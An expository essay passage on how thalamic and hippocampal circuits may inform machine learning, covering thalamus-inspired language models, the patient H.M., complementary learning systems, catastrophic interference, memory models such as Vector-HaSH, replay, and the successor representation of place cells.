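In 2021, Randall O'Reilly and colleagues proposed that the pulvinar compares predictions with outcomes. In their theory, many weak fibres from the cortex produce a prediction in the pulvinar of what the eyes are about to see. About ten times a second, strong fibres from layer 5 replace the prediction with the actual input, and the cortex learns from the difference. Trained on unlabelled images of moving objects, their simulated visual system learned to group the objects by shape, much as people do.

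This might explain how a brain learns from prediction errors, but it gives engineers little reason to build an artificial pulvinar. Ordinary training already uses a language model's prediction errors to adjust every weight. A pulvinar-like part would be more useful in a machine whose parts had to learn locally, without a central program to calculate their errors.

In *A detailed theory of thalamic and cortical microcircuits for predictive visual inference*, George, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2025) began with a computer vision model that already performed well and asked how brain circuits could carry out its calculations. Their theory gives the thalamic pathway a role and explains several illusions, including one in which people see the edge of a shape that isn't drawn. The researchers derived the thalamus's proposed role from the model, so the model's success at vision is not evidence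 that copying the thalamus improved it.

In *A model of thalamo-cortical interaction for incremental binding in mental contour-tracing*, Schmid and Neumann (2025) suggest that the higher-order thalamus could save wiring. Their model starts at a marked point and traces one line past distracting lines nearby. A single thalamic map records which locations belong to the chosen line, and every level of the visual cortex reads and updates it, so the levels can share their progress. Their argument concerns the efficiency of a brain-like circuit, and they did not test whether other computer vision systems would benefit.

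### A thalamic router in a language model

Language models are a stricter test because other designs already work well. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (Khadangi, 2026) presents TRC², a model designed to keep learning new material without losing the old. Each of its "cortical columns" is a whole transformer layer, unlike the half-millimetre cylinder in the brain. The layer contains attention followed by a mixture of experts, a set of small networks from which a learned router picks a few for each token (a word or part of a word). TRC² also has a hippocampal part that stores surprising states and replays earlier text.

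The thalamic router sits between one column and the next. For each token, it works as follows:

1. It compresses the column's output, which has 768 numbers in the main version, to 64.
2. It transforms those 64 numbers to make a local signal.
3. It averages the compressed outputs for all earlier tokens in the passage and transforms the average to make a background signal.
4. It measures how far the current token's compressed output is from that average. This "surprise" score helps to set how much of the background signal to add to the local one.
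5. It makes the 64 channels compete. Each has a gate between 0 and 1, and the router divides each gate by an amount that rises with the average gate in its group.
6. It expands the result to 768 numbers and adds it to the queries in the next column's attention.

The fifth step imitates the thalamic reticular nucleus by reducing a channel's gate more when the average gate in its group is higher. If the competition strength is 1, a gate of 0.8 falls to 0.73 when the group average is 0.1, but to 0.44 when the average is 0.8.

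Every token passes through every column in the same order, so the thalamic router, despite its name, doesn't choose where tokens go. It only changes what each column looks up in the earlier text. In physiological terms it is a modulator, because the main signal travels directly from column to column. It acts more like MD does on the mouse prefrontal cortex than like the thalamus in the touch pathway, where thalamic cells drive the next cortical area.

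Khadangi trained versions with 149 million to 560 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights), which is small by current standards. They trained on about 2.9 billion tokens in total, first from web text, then Wikipedia articles, then school mathematics problems. The comparison models, some designed for continual learning, had 144 million to 545 million parameters. They included an ordinary transformer, two mixture-of-experts designs and Mamba, which compresses earlier text into a running state.

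The main measure was perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. At the end of each training stage, the main version of TRC², with 226 million parameters, scored 38 on web text, 22 on Wikipedia and 31 on mathematics. The best scores among the other designs were 64, 29 and about 1,200. TRC² also forgot less, with an average rise in log perplexity on earlier material of 0.44, compared with 1.07 to 1.41 for the other designs. It kept its advantage when Khadangi tried the three kinds of text in every other order.

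Khadangi then removed the brain-inspired parts from the main version. The table gives perplexity after all three stages of training:

| Version | Web text | Wikipedia | Mathematics | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 990 | 69 | 31 | 0.44 |
| No thalamic part | 1,285 | 55 | 31 | 0.56 |
| No hippocampal part | 2,016 | 613 | 27 | 0.76 |
| Neither part | 2,050 | 550 | 27 | 0.78 |

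Removing the thalamic part increased forgetting on this measure, although the part held less than 0.1 per cent of the parameters. But the model without it did better on Wikipedia and no worse on mathematics by the end. Two other measures of forgetting, based on the accuracy of the predicted text, hardly changed. When the hippocampal part was already missing, removing the thalamic part raised the forgetting score only from 0.76 to 0.78. So the thalamic part seems to help mainly when the model also has its memory and replay system, though the table gives no margins of error.

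Khadangi attributes the reduced forgetting to the thalamic and hippocampal parts, but they account for only some of it. With neither part, TRC² still scored 0.78, well below the best comparison score of 1.07. The lead on mathematics cannot come from them, because perplexity there was lowest with both removed. The very large perplexity gap on mathematics is also misleading, because TRC² predicted 57 per cent of the tokens correctly and the best comparison model predicted 55 per cent. The gap probably reflects how confident the other models were when they were wrong.

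TRC² does not solve the problem of forgetting either. The complete version's perplexity on web text rose from 38 at the end of the first stage to 990 after the other two.

### A gate with two parameters

Jeong (2026), in *A Miniature Brain Transformer*, gives a 3.7-million-parameter model counterparts of several brain regions. Its thalamic part controls how strongly the model writes new information to a temporary store with 32 slots. The gate opens when attention concentrates on a few slots and closes when attention spreads evenly over all of them. The formula is

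*g* = *σ*(*w*(*H*max − *H*) + *b*)

where *H* measures how widely attention is spread, *H*max is its largest possible value, and *σ* squeezes the result to between 0 and 1. The model learns only *w* and *b*.

Jeong tested the model on two artificial tasks. One was to remember 32 arbitrary pairs of symbols and answer four questions about them, and the other was to continue a count that returns to 0 after 9. Every version got the counting task right. On the memory task, an ordinary transformer scored 5.1 per cent, a version with two memory banks scored 5.2 per cent, one that added the thalamic gate scored 5.3 per cent, and the complete "miniature brain" scored 4.7 per cent.

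The gate made no useful difference, but one task was too easy and the other too hard for every version, so a difference could hardly have shown up. Jeong blames the poor recall on the limited number of slots. Adding a part modelled on the prefrontal cortex made the two banks specialise in different tasks, but it didn't improve accuracy on either task.

The gate is a rule for writing to memory when attention is focused. Jeong compares it to the burst and tonic firing of relay cells, but the resemblance is loose because bursting depends on a cell's recent voltage, whereas the gate depends only on the current spread of attention.

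### Did the biology do any work?

Engineers used gates long before these designs. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with gated memory cells, in 1997. Jeong says the way neurons combine inputs on their branches inspired the gates. But the LSTM solved a mathematical problem. In older recurrent networks, the error signals used for training tended to vanish over long sequences.

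An LSTM's memory cell closely resembles the one-neuron loop. If the loop equation advances in steps of length *τ*, it becomes

*x*(next) = 0.9*g* × *x*(now)

The neuron keeps 90 per cent of its activity at each step when the gate is open and none when it is closed. The "forget gate" that later researchers added to the LSTM does the same thing when its value is 0.9 or 0. The LSTM calculates that value at each step from its input and recent activity, so it also learns when to open the gate. CABRA's shared network, its "cortex", is an LSTM, so it has gates even without the thalamus-like part.

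Selecting thalamic loops for different movements is similar to a mixture of experts. In both, a selector chooses which learned calculation to apply while the rest of the network stays the same. Each column of TRC² has one expert that is always active and eight others, from which an ordinary router picks two for each token. The model therefore still had plenty of selective processing without its thalamic part. The experiment measured the benefit of adding one more gate to a network that already had many, which could be why the benefit was small.

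The biology may still suggest a slower kind of gate, which engineers use less. A mixture-of-experts router usually chooses experts again for every token, whereas MD cells in mice represent a context that lasts for many trials. A small, slowly changing signal that represents the current situation and reaches the whole network could be useful when tasks change without warning. TRC² has only part of this, because its background average builds up over a passage of 1,024 tokens and resets for the next, so it can't carry a context between passages.

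To find out whether the biological details matter, researchers could train several versions of one language model on the same text, with the same replay system, number of parameters and amount of computation. One version would use Khadangi's router. Another would use a plain gate that also compresses each column's output to 64 numbers and adjusts the next column's queries, but has no running average, surprise score or competition. A third would put the extra parameters into the experts. Each version should be trained several times from different random starting weights, and the text should sometimes change subject or task without a signal. If the thalamic router and the plain gate did equally well, and both beat the version with larger experts, the benefit would come from gating in general. If the thalamic router did better than the plain gate, removing the running average, surprise score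 and competition one at a time would show which of them was worth copying from the brain.

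## Why might a brain need a hippocampus as well as a neocortex to learn?

In Khadangi's language model, removing the hippocampal part increased forgetting more than removing the thalamic part did. The idea that a learner needs a hippocampal part goes back to patients who lost their hippocampus in surgery. The best known is Henry Molaison, called H.M. in research papers.

H.M. had epileptic seizures from the age of 10, and by 27 he could no longer work. In September 1953 the surgeon William Scoville removed the inner part of both temporal lobes, going back about 8 centimetres from their tips. *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions* (Scoville and Milner, 1957) estimated that this destroyed the front two-thirds of the hippocampus on each side, along with the amygdala and nearby cortex. The seizures became less disabling, but H.M. could no longer recognise the hospital staff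 or find his way to the bathroom. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of Brenda Milner, the psychologist who tested him, he could not remember the meal. Ten months after his family moved house, he still did not know the new address, though he remembered the old one perfectly.

The operation left his intelligence intact. In 1955 he scored 112 on an IQ test, up from 104 just before surgery, perhaps because he was less drowsy. Other tests revealed no problem with perception, abstract thinking or reasoning. But his memory quotient was 67, on a scale where the average is about 100. Patients like him could keep a three-digit number in mind for several minutes, but forgot it as soon as something distracted them.

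Scoville and Milner also studied nine other patients, and the comparison suggested that damage to the hippocampus caused the memory loss. A woman who had lost only the tissue in front of it, including the amygdala, had a memory quotient of 125. A patient who had lost the hippocampus on one side had no lasting memory problem. Every patient with hippocampal damage on both sides had some memory loss.

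The damage to H.M.'s brain was less clear-cut than his surgeon's notes suggested. *Postmortem examination of patient H.M.'s brain based on histological sectioning* (Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues, 2014) found about 2 cubic centimetres of healthy-looking hippocampus on each side. But less than 7 per cent of the entorhinal cortex remained on either side, so the surviving hippocampus had probably lost most of its input from the neocortex. H.M.'s case is therefore evidence about the combined loss of hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. Another patient, R.B., provides evidence about the hippocampus alone. He had damage to the cells of CA1, part of the hippocampus, and similar but milder memory problems, according to *Memory in Psychiatric Disorders*.

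H.M. could still learn some things. Over three days he got better at tracing a star while seeing his hand only in a mirror, although he did not remember the task from one day to the next. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* points out that he was given the instructions again each time, so the result does not show that motor skill does not require factual knowledge. Over the years he also learned a few facts about celebrities, probably through repetition. His general knowledge from before the operation was intact. Scoville and Milner thought his early memories were intact too, but later testing found that he could describe people and places from his youth only in general terms and could not recall particular episodes.

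So H.M. kept most of his semantic memory (general knowledge of facts and meanings) and could add to it very slowly, but he could not form new episodic memories (memories of particular events). Most of his neocortex was still there, so it isn't obvious why he couldn't form them.

### A slow learner and a fast one

*Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly, 1995) proposed an answer based on how artificial neural networks learn. In this theory, each experience changes the connections of the neocortex slightly, so the neocortex gradually learns what many experiences have in common. The same experience changes the connections of the hippocampus much more, which lets the hippocampus store a single event. The hippocampus, which the paper describes as the "teacher" of the neocortex, later reactivates the event, and each of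 these reactivations, called replay, changes the neocortex a little more.

To show what slow learning achieves, they repeated an experiment by the psychologist David Rumelhart. A network learned facts about plants and animals, for example, that a robin can grow, move and fly. After 200 passes through the facts, it represented plants differently from animals. After 500, it also separated birds from fish and trees from flowers, although nobody had programmed it to form these groups. If it then learned only that a sparrow is a bird, it could infer what a sparrow can do, because it represented sparrows much as it did robins and canaries.

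This kind of learning works only if each change to the connections is small. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016), in *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?*, give two reasons. A single experience is only one sample of the world, and a large change would give it too much influence. The best change to one connection also depends on all the others, which are nearly random at first.

McClelland and colleagues next taught the network that penguins are birds that swim and cannot fly. When they presented this fact repeatedly by itself, the network learned it quickly but began to treat other animals as swimmers that can't fly. When they mixed it in with the old facts, the network learned it more slowly but kept nearly everything it had learned before. They call the second method interleaved learning.

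The damage can be much worse with arbitrary facts. In a standard memory experiment, people learn pairs of words such as "locomotive–dishtowel", then new pairs such as "locomotive–banana". After learning the new pairs well, they still remember more than half of the old ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen gave a network a similar task, and it lost virtually all the old pairs before it got a single new one right. This effect became known as catastrophic interference.

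### Interference in a very small memory

An example with two memories shows where the interference comes from. Suppose a network stores a value, such as 1 for "safe" or −1 for "dangerous", under a key, which is a list of numbers describing the situation. A Hebbian network strengthens the connection between cells that are active together. In its simplest form, it multiplies each key by its value and adds the result to a running total, *M*. To recall a value, it multiplies each number in the cue by the corresponding number in *M* and adds up the products.

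1. Storing 1 under the key (1, 0) makes *M* = (1, 0).
2. Storing −1 under the key (0.8, 0.6) makes *M* = (1, 0) − (0.8, 0.6) = (0.2, −0.6).
3. Recalling from the first key gives 1 × 0.2 + 0 × (−0.6) = 0.2.

The answer should have been 1. The two keys overlap by 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8, so recall from the first key also brings back 80 per cent of the second value. If the second key were (0, 1), the keys would be orthogonal (they would not overlap), *M* would be (1, −1), and recall from the first key would give exactly 1.

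However, orthogonal keys prevent the memory from generalising, because generalisation relies on the same overlap that causes interference. If the memory has stored only the first value, the cue (0.8, 0.6) recalls 0.8, a reasonable guess that a similar situation is also fairly safe. The cue (0, 1) recalls 0, which provides no guess about the new situation.

A memory can do better with overlapping keys if it corrects its own errors, as networks do in ordinary training. Suppose it adjusts *M* until the first answer is right, then adjusts it until the second is right. It now gets the first one badly wrong, with −0.44 instead of 1. But if it keeps alternating between the two, both errors shrink:

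| Method | Recall from first key (should be 1) | Recall from second key (should be −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hebbian, overlapping keys | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Hebbian, orthogonal keys | 1 | −1 |
| Error-correcting, each learned once, overlapping keys | −0.44 | −1 |
| Error-correcting, ten rounds of alternation, overlapping keys | 0.97 | −1 |

Alternating between the two examples works because one setting, *M* = (1, −3), gives the right answer to both. But the first example has to keep recurring, and most events happen only once. McClelland and colleagues think the hippocampus solves this by storing the event under a key nearly orthogonal to the others, then presenting it to the neocortex many times, mixed in with other experience.

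### Pattern separation and pattern completion

Similar events produce overlapping activity in the neocortex. Parking a bicycle by the same fence on Monday and Tuesday would give two keys like (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and memory could easily blur them. In the standard account, the dentate gyrus reduces the overlap before CA3 stores anything, which theorists call pattern separation. Very few dentate cells are active at once, so two similar events can activate almost entirely different sets. Each dentate cell also contacts only a few cells in CA3. In a 2018 theory by Edmund Rolls, whose summary Sharkey reprints in *The Hippocampus*, these few connections make the pattern in CA3 nearly random and therefore unlike any earlier one.

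During recall, CA3 does the opposite and completes a pattern from a fragment, as Marr proposed. Suppose four connected cells have the activities 1, 1, −1 and −1 during an event, and Hebbian learning sets the connection between each pair to the product of their activities. Later, a cue restores only the first three. The fourth cell receives (−1 × 1) + (−1 × 1) + (1 × −1) = −3. Because the total is negative, the cell returns to −1, which completes the pattern.

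Storing a new memory can conflict with recalling an old one from a partial cue. During a new experience, the connections that complete patterns would tend to pull the hippocampal region CA3 back to an old memory, so it might never form a new one. Kunze and Treves regard the dentate gyrus as a mammalian solution to this conflict. Its strong connections could force a new pattern on CA3 during learning. During recall, the direct path from the entorhinal cortex to CA3, which skips the dentate gyrus, could provide the cue.

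Recordings broadly support the idea of separate codes. When rats explore a maze, cells in CA3 fire in much more specific places than cells in the entorhinal cortex do, and fewer of them are active at a time. *Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) describes a study of food-storing birds in which groups of hippocampal cells fired in a distinct pattern for each of more than 100 hiding places, and even for different visits to the same one. The pattern returned when the bird retrieved the food. The bird hippocampus is laid out differently from the rat's, so it evidently builds separate codes in its own way.

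The case for pattern completion in CA3 is less secure. Neher, Cheng and Wiskott (2015), in *Memory Storage Fidelity in the Hippocampal Circuit*, simulated the standard model and found that the connections within CA3 improved recall of random patterns only when the cues were very noisy. With more realistic input from the entorhinal cortex, these connections made recall worse. Completion may still happen, perhaps elsewhere in the circuit.

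Another difficulty is that the hippocampus also seems to help with generalisation, which separate codes should make harder. People who learn that A goes with B and that B goes with C can quickly work out that A is linked to C, and the hippocampus takes part in this. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus keeps the two memories apart but uses the result of one recall as the cue for the next, so A would bring back B, and B would bring back C.

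### An index to the neocortex

A hippocampus that stored every detail of an event would need enormous capacity. In 1986 Timothy Teyler and Pascal DiScenna suggested that it stores an index instead. The sight of the bicycle, the sound of traffic and the feel of the cold handlebars would remain as patterns in different areas of the neocortex, and the hippocampus would store a small code that links them. When a cue activated the code, the code would reactivate the patterns.

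Gershman and colleagues restate this idea in the language of modern AI. They propose that the hippocampus holds keys, which are good for finding memories, and the neocortex holds values, which are good for representing their contents. This separation would let keys be as different as possible while the values for similar events stay similar. Memories could then avoid interfering with each other without losing the overlap that generalisation depends on.

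The small Hebbian memory is closely related to attention in a transformer. The first key matches the first memory by 1 and the second by 0.8, and the stored values are 1 and −1, so recall gives 1 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = 0.2. A transformer converts such matches into shares that add up to 1, and the conversion can exaggerate small differences. Multiplying the matches by 20 first makes the shares about 98 and 2 per cent, and recall rises to 0.96. A memory can therefore separate similar items when it reads them as well as when it stores them. But if the differences are exaggerated too much, a little noise in the cue can bring back the wrong memory entirely.

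This similarity is mathematical and does not make attention a model of the hippocampus. *From Observation to Intervention* (Salehjahromi, Zadegan and colleagues, 2026) warns against calling part of a language model an artificial hippocampus just because it helps retrieve information.

Some psychological evidence fits the key-value account. In one experiment, people learned where words appeared on a circle. As time passed, they forgot more of the locations completely, but they recalled the rest as accurately as before. This suggests that the forgetting came more from failing to find memories than from the memories fading. People can also judge whether they know the answer to a trivia question faster than they can give it, as if they had matched the key but not yet retrieved the value.

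Gershman and colleagues even suggest that the brain may never erase a memory. This is hard to test, because a memory that no cue can reach looks the same as an erased one. The error-correcting memory at least shows that the idea is possible. After learning each item once, it returns −0.44 for the first key. But the cue (0.6, −0.8), which doesn't overlap with the second key, still retrieves 0.6 from the first memory.

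H.M. lost his recent memories but kept his general knowledge. This is a problem for the simplest version of the index theory, which holds that the neocortex can retrieve nothing without an index in the hippocampus. At least for facts, the neocortex must eventually form links of its own. H.M.'s inability to recall episodes from his youth fits the index theory better.

### Vector-HaSH and its capacity

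In many models of memory, recall works well until the number of stored memories reaches a limit, then fails for nearly all of them. Theorists call this a memory cliff. People's memories get worse more gradually. Chandra, Sharma and colleagues (2025) designed Vector-HaSH, a model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex that avoids the cliff by preparing its keys in advance. Its three layers are grid cells (cells in the entorhinal cortex that fire when an animal is at any of several regularly spaced places), hippocampal cells and sensory cells.

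The grid cells form several groups, and each group can settle into any of a fixed set of states. Every combination of states produces its own pattern in the hippocampal layer through connections that are random and never change. Together, the combinations provide a ready-made set of keys, which the modellers call a scaffold. To store an event, the model uses Hebbian learning to link one of these patterns with the sensory input. To recall it, the model does the following:

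1. A partial cue activates a rough version of the hippocampal pattern.
2. The grid cells settle into the nearest valid combination of states, which removes the errors.
3. That combination restores the exact hippocampal pattern, and the learned connections reconstruct the sensory details.

The number of possible keys grows very fast because each added group multiplies it. Groups with 9, 16 and 25 states have only 50 states in total but can form 3,600 combinations. A fourth group with 49 states would raise the number to 176,400. *Modeling spatial mapping, memory and their underlying mechanisms in the hippocampal complex* reports that MESH, the general design of which Vector-HaSH is one example, has exponential capacity, and that recall quality declines gradually as the number of memories grows.

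The large number refers only to the keys. The details of every memory depend on the same limited set of learned connections, so the more events these connections store, the less accurately the model can reconstruct each one.

The scaffold may also explain memory palaces, a technique in which people remember a long list by imagining its items along a familiar route. In MIT's *How one brain circuit encodes memories both places and events*, Ila Fiete, the senior researcher, calls Vector-HaSH a "first-draft model". It cleans up a cue through the loop between the hippocampus and the grid cells, whereas the standard account relies on the connections within CA3. If Vector-HaSH is correct, the poor performance of CA3 in the simulations by Neher and colleagues would matter less.

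### Does replay teach the neocortex?

Complementary learning depends on memories moving gradually from one system to the other, a process neuroscientists call consolidation. An early hint of it came from H.M., who had forgotten that a favourite uncle had died three years before his operation but remembered much older things. According to Kunze and Treves, later tests put the start of his memory gap at about 11 years before the operation.

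Animal experiments provide better evidence because researchers can choose when the damage happens. In one study, rats learned which food another rat had eaten, and in another, they learned to expect an electric shock in a certain cage. If researchers damaged the hippocampal system within a day of the learning, the rats performed no better than chance. If researchers waited longer, the rats remembered much more. McClelland and colleagues note that this rules out a simpler explanation, in which the brain makes a short-lived copy of the memory in the hippocampus and a lasting one elsewhere at the same time. If so, the damaged rats would do worse after a longer wait, or at best equally well, because the lasting copy could only fade.

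Direct evidence of replay comes from sleeping and resting rats. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 cells in CA1 at once. Cells that fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together when it slept afterwards, but not when it had slept beforehand. Later experiments found that cells often repeat the order in which they fired along a path, about 20 times faster than in the original experience. This happens mostly during sharp-wave ripples, brief bursts of activity that begin in the hippocampus and spread to the neocortex. Matching patterns also appear in the entorhinal cortex and more distant cortical areas.

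These recordings show that replay happens, but not whether it has any effect. Kumaran and colleagues cite three studies in which disrupting the ripples in rats after learning significantly impaired consolidation, so replay is probably not just a side effect of rest. However, ripples may also strengthen a memory within the hippocampus itself, so disrupting them could weaken the original copy as well as interrupt the neocortex's training. The experiments are therefore better evidence that ripples help memories last than of how they do it.

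Replay also reproduces experience less faithfully than the original theory suggested. It can join parts of different paths into a new shortcut, and it favours paths that led to rewards. Kumaran and colleagues think this bias is useful. If a child has met many friendly dogs and one that attacked, replaying the attack more often would give it extra weight, so that the friendly encounters don't outweigh it. They add that the same process could go wrong in post-traumatic stress disorder, in which one terrible memory keeps returning.

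It is still unclear how the brain mixes new memories with old ones. The hippocampus might replay both, but it may no longer store the oldest. Or the neocortex might generate examples from what it has already learned while the hippocampus replays recent events. In the small memory, that would mean retrieving the answer to the first key before learning the second, then using that answer as a practice example.

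### Rats that learn new facts in a day

The main challenge to the theory came from Dorothy Tse and colleagues in 2007. According to Kumaran and colleagues, Tse's rats learned over several weeks that each of six flavours, tasted in a start box, meant food in a different place in an arena. They then learned two new flavour-place pairs after one trial each. When the researchers removed the hippocampus two days later, the rats still remembered the new pairs.

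Prior knowledge let the rats learn this quickly, since they did not learn new pairs as fast in an unfamiliar arena. In 2011 the team found that genes linked to changes in connections were more active in the neocortex eighty minutes after rats learned new pairs in the familiar arena than after rats had learned new pairs in an unfamiliar one. The 1995 theory had suggested that the neocortex needs a long time to absorb new memories safely, so two days was surprisingly short.

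James McClelland replied in 2013 with the same kind of network that had struggled with the penguin. He first trained it on plants and animals, then taught it about a new animal. The network learned quickly about a bird that could fly, without forgetting what it had learned before. It learned slowly about a bird that could swim but not fly, and needed practice on the old examples to avoid forgetting. The learning rate was the same in both cases, but the connections changed more when the new fact fitted the old ones, because the network already had a suitable way to represent it.

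Kumaran and colleagues therefore revised the theory to describe learning in the neocortex as "prior-knowledge dependent, rather than being slow per se". The change is substantial, but it follows from the original argument about interference. A new fact that agrees with old ones pushes the connections in a similar direction, so learning it interferes less with what is already stored. If both values in the small memory had been 1, the overlap between the keys would have done much less harm.

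McClelland's simulation only loosely matches the experiment, though. An animal that is a bird can probably fly, but knowing where to find the food for six flavours does not help a rat work out where to find it for a seventh. The rats' earlier training may have given them a good map of the arena and the general rule that flavours indicate places, but they still had to learn an arbitrary pairing. The simulation is therefore better at explaining why familiar kinds of information are easy to absorb than at explaining how the rats learned the new pairing.

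Tse's rats didn't learn with the neocortex alone either. When the researchers damaged the hippocampus just before teaching the new pairs, the rats learned them very poorly. The experiments show that the neocortex may need the hippocampus for days rather than months or years, but not that it can learn without the hippocampus from the start.

### Two organs, or two rates of learning?

The theory of complementary learning systems gives a reason to doubt the simpler view, close to Hawkins's, that the hippocampus is just neocortex with a higher learning rate. In the small memory, learning faster with overlapping keys damaged what was already stored. The error-correcting version learned the second item completely in one step, but that step changed its answer for the first from 1 to −0.44. A fast learner therefore also needs keys with little overlap, while a learner that generalises needs keys that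 overlap, and one set of connections cannot easily provide both.

The brain also seems to have more than two learning rates. McClelland and colleagues suggested that the areas around the hippocampus learn at an intermediate speed, which would explain why damage that includes them causes worse amnesia. *Slow synaptic plasticity from the hippocampus underlies gradual mapping and fragmentation* describes a version of the Vector-HaSH model that has a second, slower kind of learning. Tse's results show that the neocortex can learn quickly too. The two systems therefore differ more reliably in how they represent events than in how fast they learn.

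The argument requires one store that keeps events separate, another that combines them, and some way for the first to supply examples to the second, but the two stores need not be separate organs. In mammals, much of the first store is in the hippocampus, which is why damage there can be devastating. A different brain might mix the cells for both stores in one sheet, and a computer could keep old examples in an ordinary list.

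This makes the same-algorithm claim harder to defend if it means that the hippocampus and neocortex differ only in speed. Byrnes's looser version, in which areas run one program with different settings, is easier to defend because the number of active cells could be one of the settings. The single-network claim is separate, since one program can contain two sets of connections. In *Episodic looking*, Rawlinson and Kowadlo (2026) built an image classifier with two such sets, in which a fast network of sparsely active units guided a slow network whose connections they had frozen. The classifier forgot less than the slow network learning alone. Its overall accuracy was slightly lower than that of rival continual-learning methods, but the rivals tested also put a small, fast learner on top of the same slow network.

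## Does the hippocampus predict as well as remember?

Many neuroscientists think the hippocampus represents what is likely to happen next as well as what has already happened, and some consider prediction its main job. Memory and prediction are related, since remembering where you left your bicycle helps you decide where to walk. The idea that the hippocampus predicts comes mostly from recordings of rats and mice finding their way around, so many of its terms refer to places.

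### Place cells, grid cells and maps

In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky described cells in the rat hippocampus that fire mainly when the rat is in one particular place. Neuroscientists call these place cells, and the area where a cell fires is its place field. In 2005 Torkel Hafting and colleagues described grid cells in the entorhinal cortex. Each grid cell fires at many places, arranged like the corners of equilateral triangles covering the floor. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (2026) calls this pattern a hexagonal lattice.

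Place cells seemed to confirm the psychologist Edward Tolman's argument, made in the 1940s, that rats have a "cognitive map" of their surroundings. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* describes how his rats learned where to find a reward in a maze and could still reach it efficiently after he drastically changed the maze's shape.

For more than 20 years after 1971, most researchers tried to explain place-cell firing by the animal's position alone. Bingman (2025), in *Emergence of orthogonal hippocampal representations during spatial learning*, points out that O'Keefe and Dostrovsky had already noticed other influences on the firing. Researchers have since found hippocampal cells that track time, another animal, the pitch of a sound or the evidence for a decision. The hippocampal map may therefore cover more than physical space.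 Theorists call each point on such a map a state, meaning a situation the animal can be in. The links between states show which can follow which.

### The successor representation

An animal could use a map to work out step by step where each action leads, which is flexible but slow. It could instead remember how good each place has been, which is fast but misleading if the food moves. Stachenfeld, Botvinick and Gershman (2017), in *The hippocampus as a predictive map*, proposed that the hippocampus uses a compromise called the successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993. For each state the animal might be in, it lists how often the animal can expect to be in every state from then on, giving later visits less weight. DeepMind's *The hippocampus as a 'predictive map'* gives the example of someone leaving work, whose hippocampus might represent the commute, the children's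 school and, further ahead, home.

Let *T* be a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other state in one step. Let *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, set how much less each further step counts. The successor representation *M* adds up the expected visits at every future step:

*M* = *I* + *γT* + *γ*²*T*² + … = (*I* − *γT*)⁻¹

Here *I* counts the animal's current state. If *r* lists the reward in each state, the value of every state is *V* = *Mr*.

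Suppose a rat always walks from A to B to C, where the episode ends, and *γ* is 0.5:

| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A reward of 10 at C is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 from A. If the reward moves to B, the value from A becomes 0.5 × 10 = 5. The rat has to learn the reward's new location, but it can keep the same map. A rat that had stored only the number 2.5 would have to walk the route again to correct it.

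Changes to the route are harder to handle. Suppose the reward is back at C, but someone puts the rat down at B and it finds a barrier blocking the way to C. The rat can correct the row for B immediately. The row for A still has 0.25 under C, so the rat will overvalue A until it walks from A to B again. A rat that stored single steps and calculated values from them could correct both values at once.

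### Which recordings fit the theory?

In this theory, each row of the table is the activity of all the place cells when the rat is in one state, and each column is one cell's activity across all the states. The cell for C fires at a quarter of its full rate at A and half its full rate at B, so its place field stretches backwards along the route.

The stretching should increase with practice. Suppose the rat starts by expecting each state to lead nowhere. After every step, it replaces the row for the state it just left with 1 for that state plus half the row for the next state. After one run, the row for A is 1, 0.5, 0, because the row for B did not yet include C when the rat left A. After a second run, it is 1, 0.5, 0.25. Stachenfeld and colleagues used smaller corrections, but the principle is the same. Place fields do stretch backwards when rats repeatedly run in one direction along a track.

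*Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession* (George, de Cothi and colleagues, 2023) proposes a plausible way for the brain to learn the successor representation quickly. Hippocampal activity rises and falls in a rhythm called theta, and within each cycle, cells for places further ahead fire later. This compresses the sequence of places from a few seconds of walking into a fraction of a second, which is short enough for connections to strengthen between cells that fire one after another.

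Other evidence also fits the theory. In one experiment, rats swam around a ring-shaped pool to a hidden platform. The section with the platform contained the most place fields, and the section just before it had the second most, much as the theory predicts. In another study, people viewed abstract pictures in an order that followed a hidden network of links. Pictures from the same cluster, which tended to lead to the same successors, produced similar patterns of activity in the hippocampus.

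The ring-shaped pool also provided evidence against the theory, which predicts larger place fields near the platform than elsewhere. They were about the same size. Stachenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their account of rewards is incomplete. *Impact of symmetry in local learning rules on predictive neural representations* adds that place fields shift in CA1 but are more stable in CA3 when the surroundings are familiar.

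A new barrier changes the firing of nearby place cells more than that of distant ones, which once looked like strong support for the theory. But a barrier changes what the animal sees and feels as well as where it can go. In *Hippocampal place cells encode global location but not connectivity*, Duvelle, Grieves and colleagues (2021) separated these effects using four identical boxes connected by swinging doors, which they could lock without changing how the boxes looked. The five rats soon pushed less on locked doors, so they had learned which routes were closed, but their place cells hardly reacted. Activity was as similar before and after the locking as it was between two sessions with every door open, and only 3 of the 56 cells with fields near a locked door changed in a way that could reflect the new route.

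A defender of the theory could reply that the researchers mainly analysed periods when the rats were foraging inside a box. A foraging rat may not expect to leave for some time, so a locked door would barely affect its near future. This reply is less convincing for cells that fire beside the doors, where even a short-range prediction should have changed.

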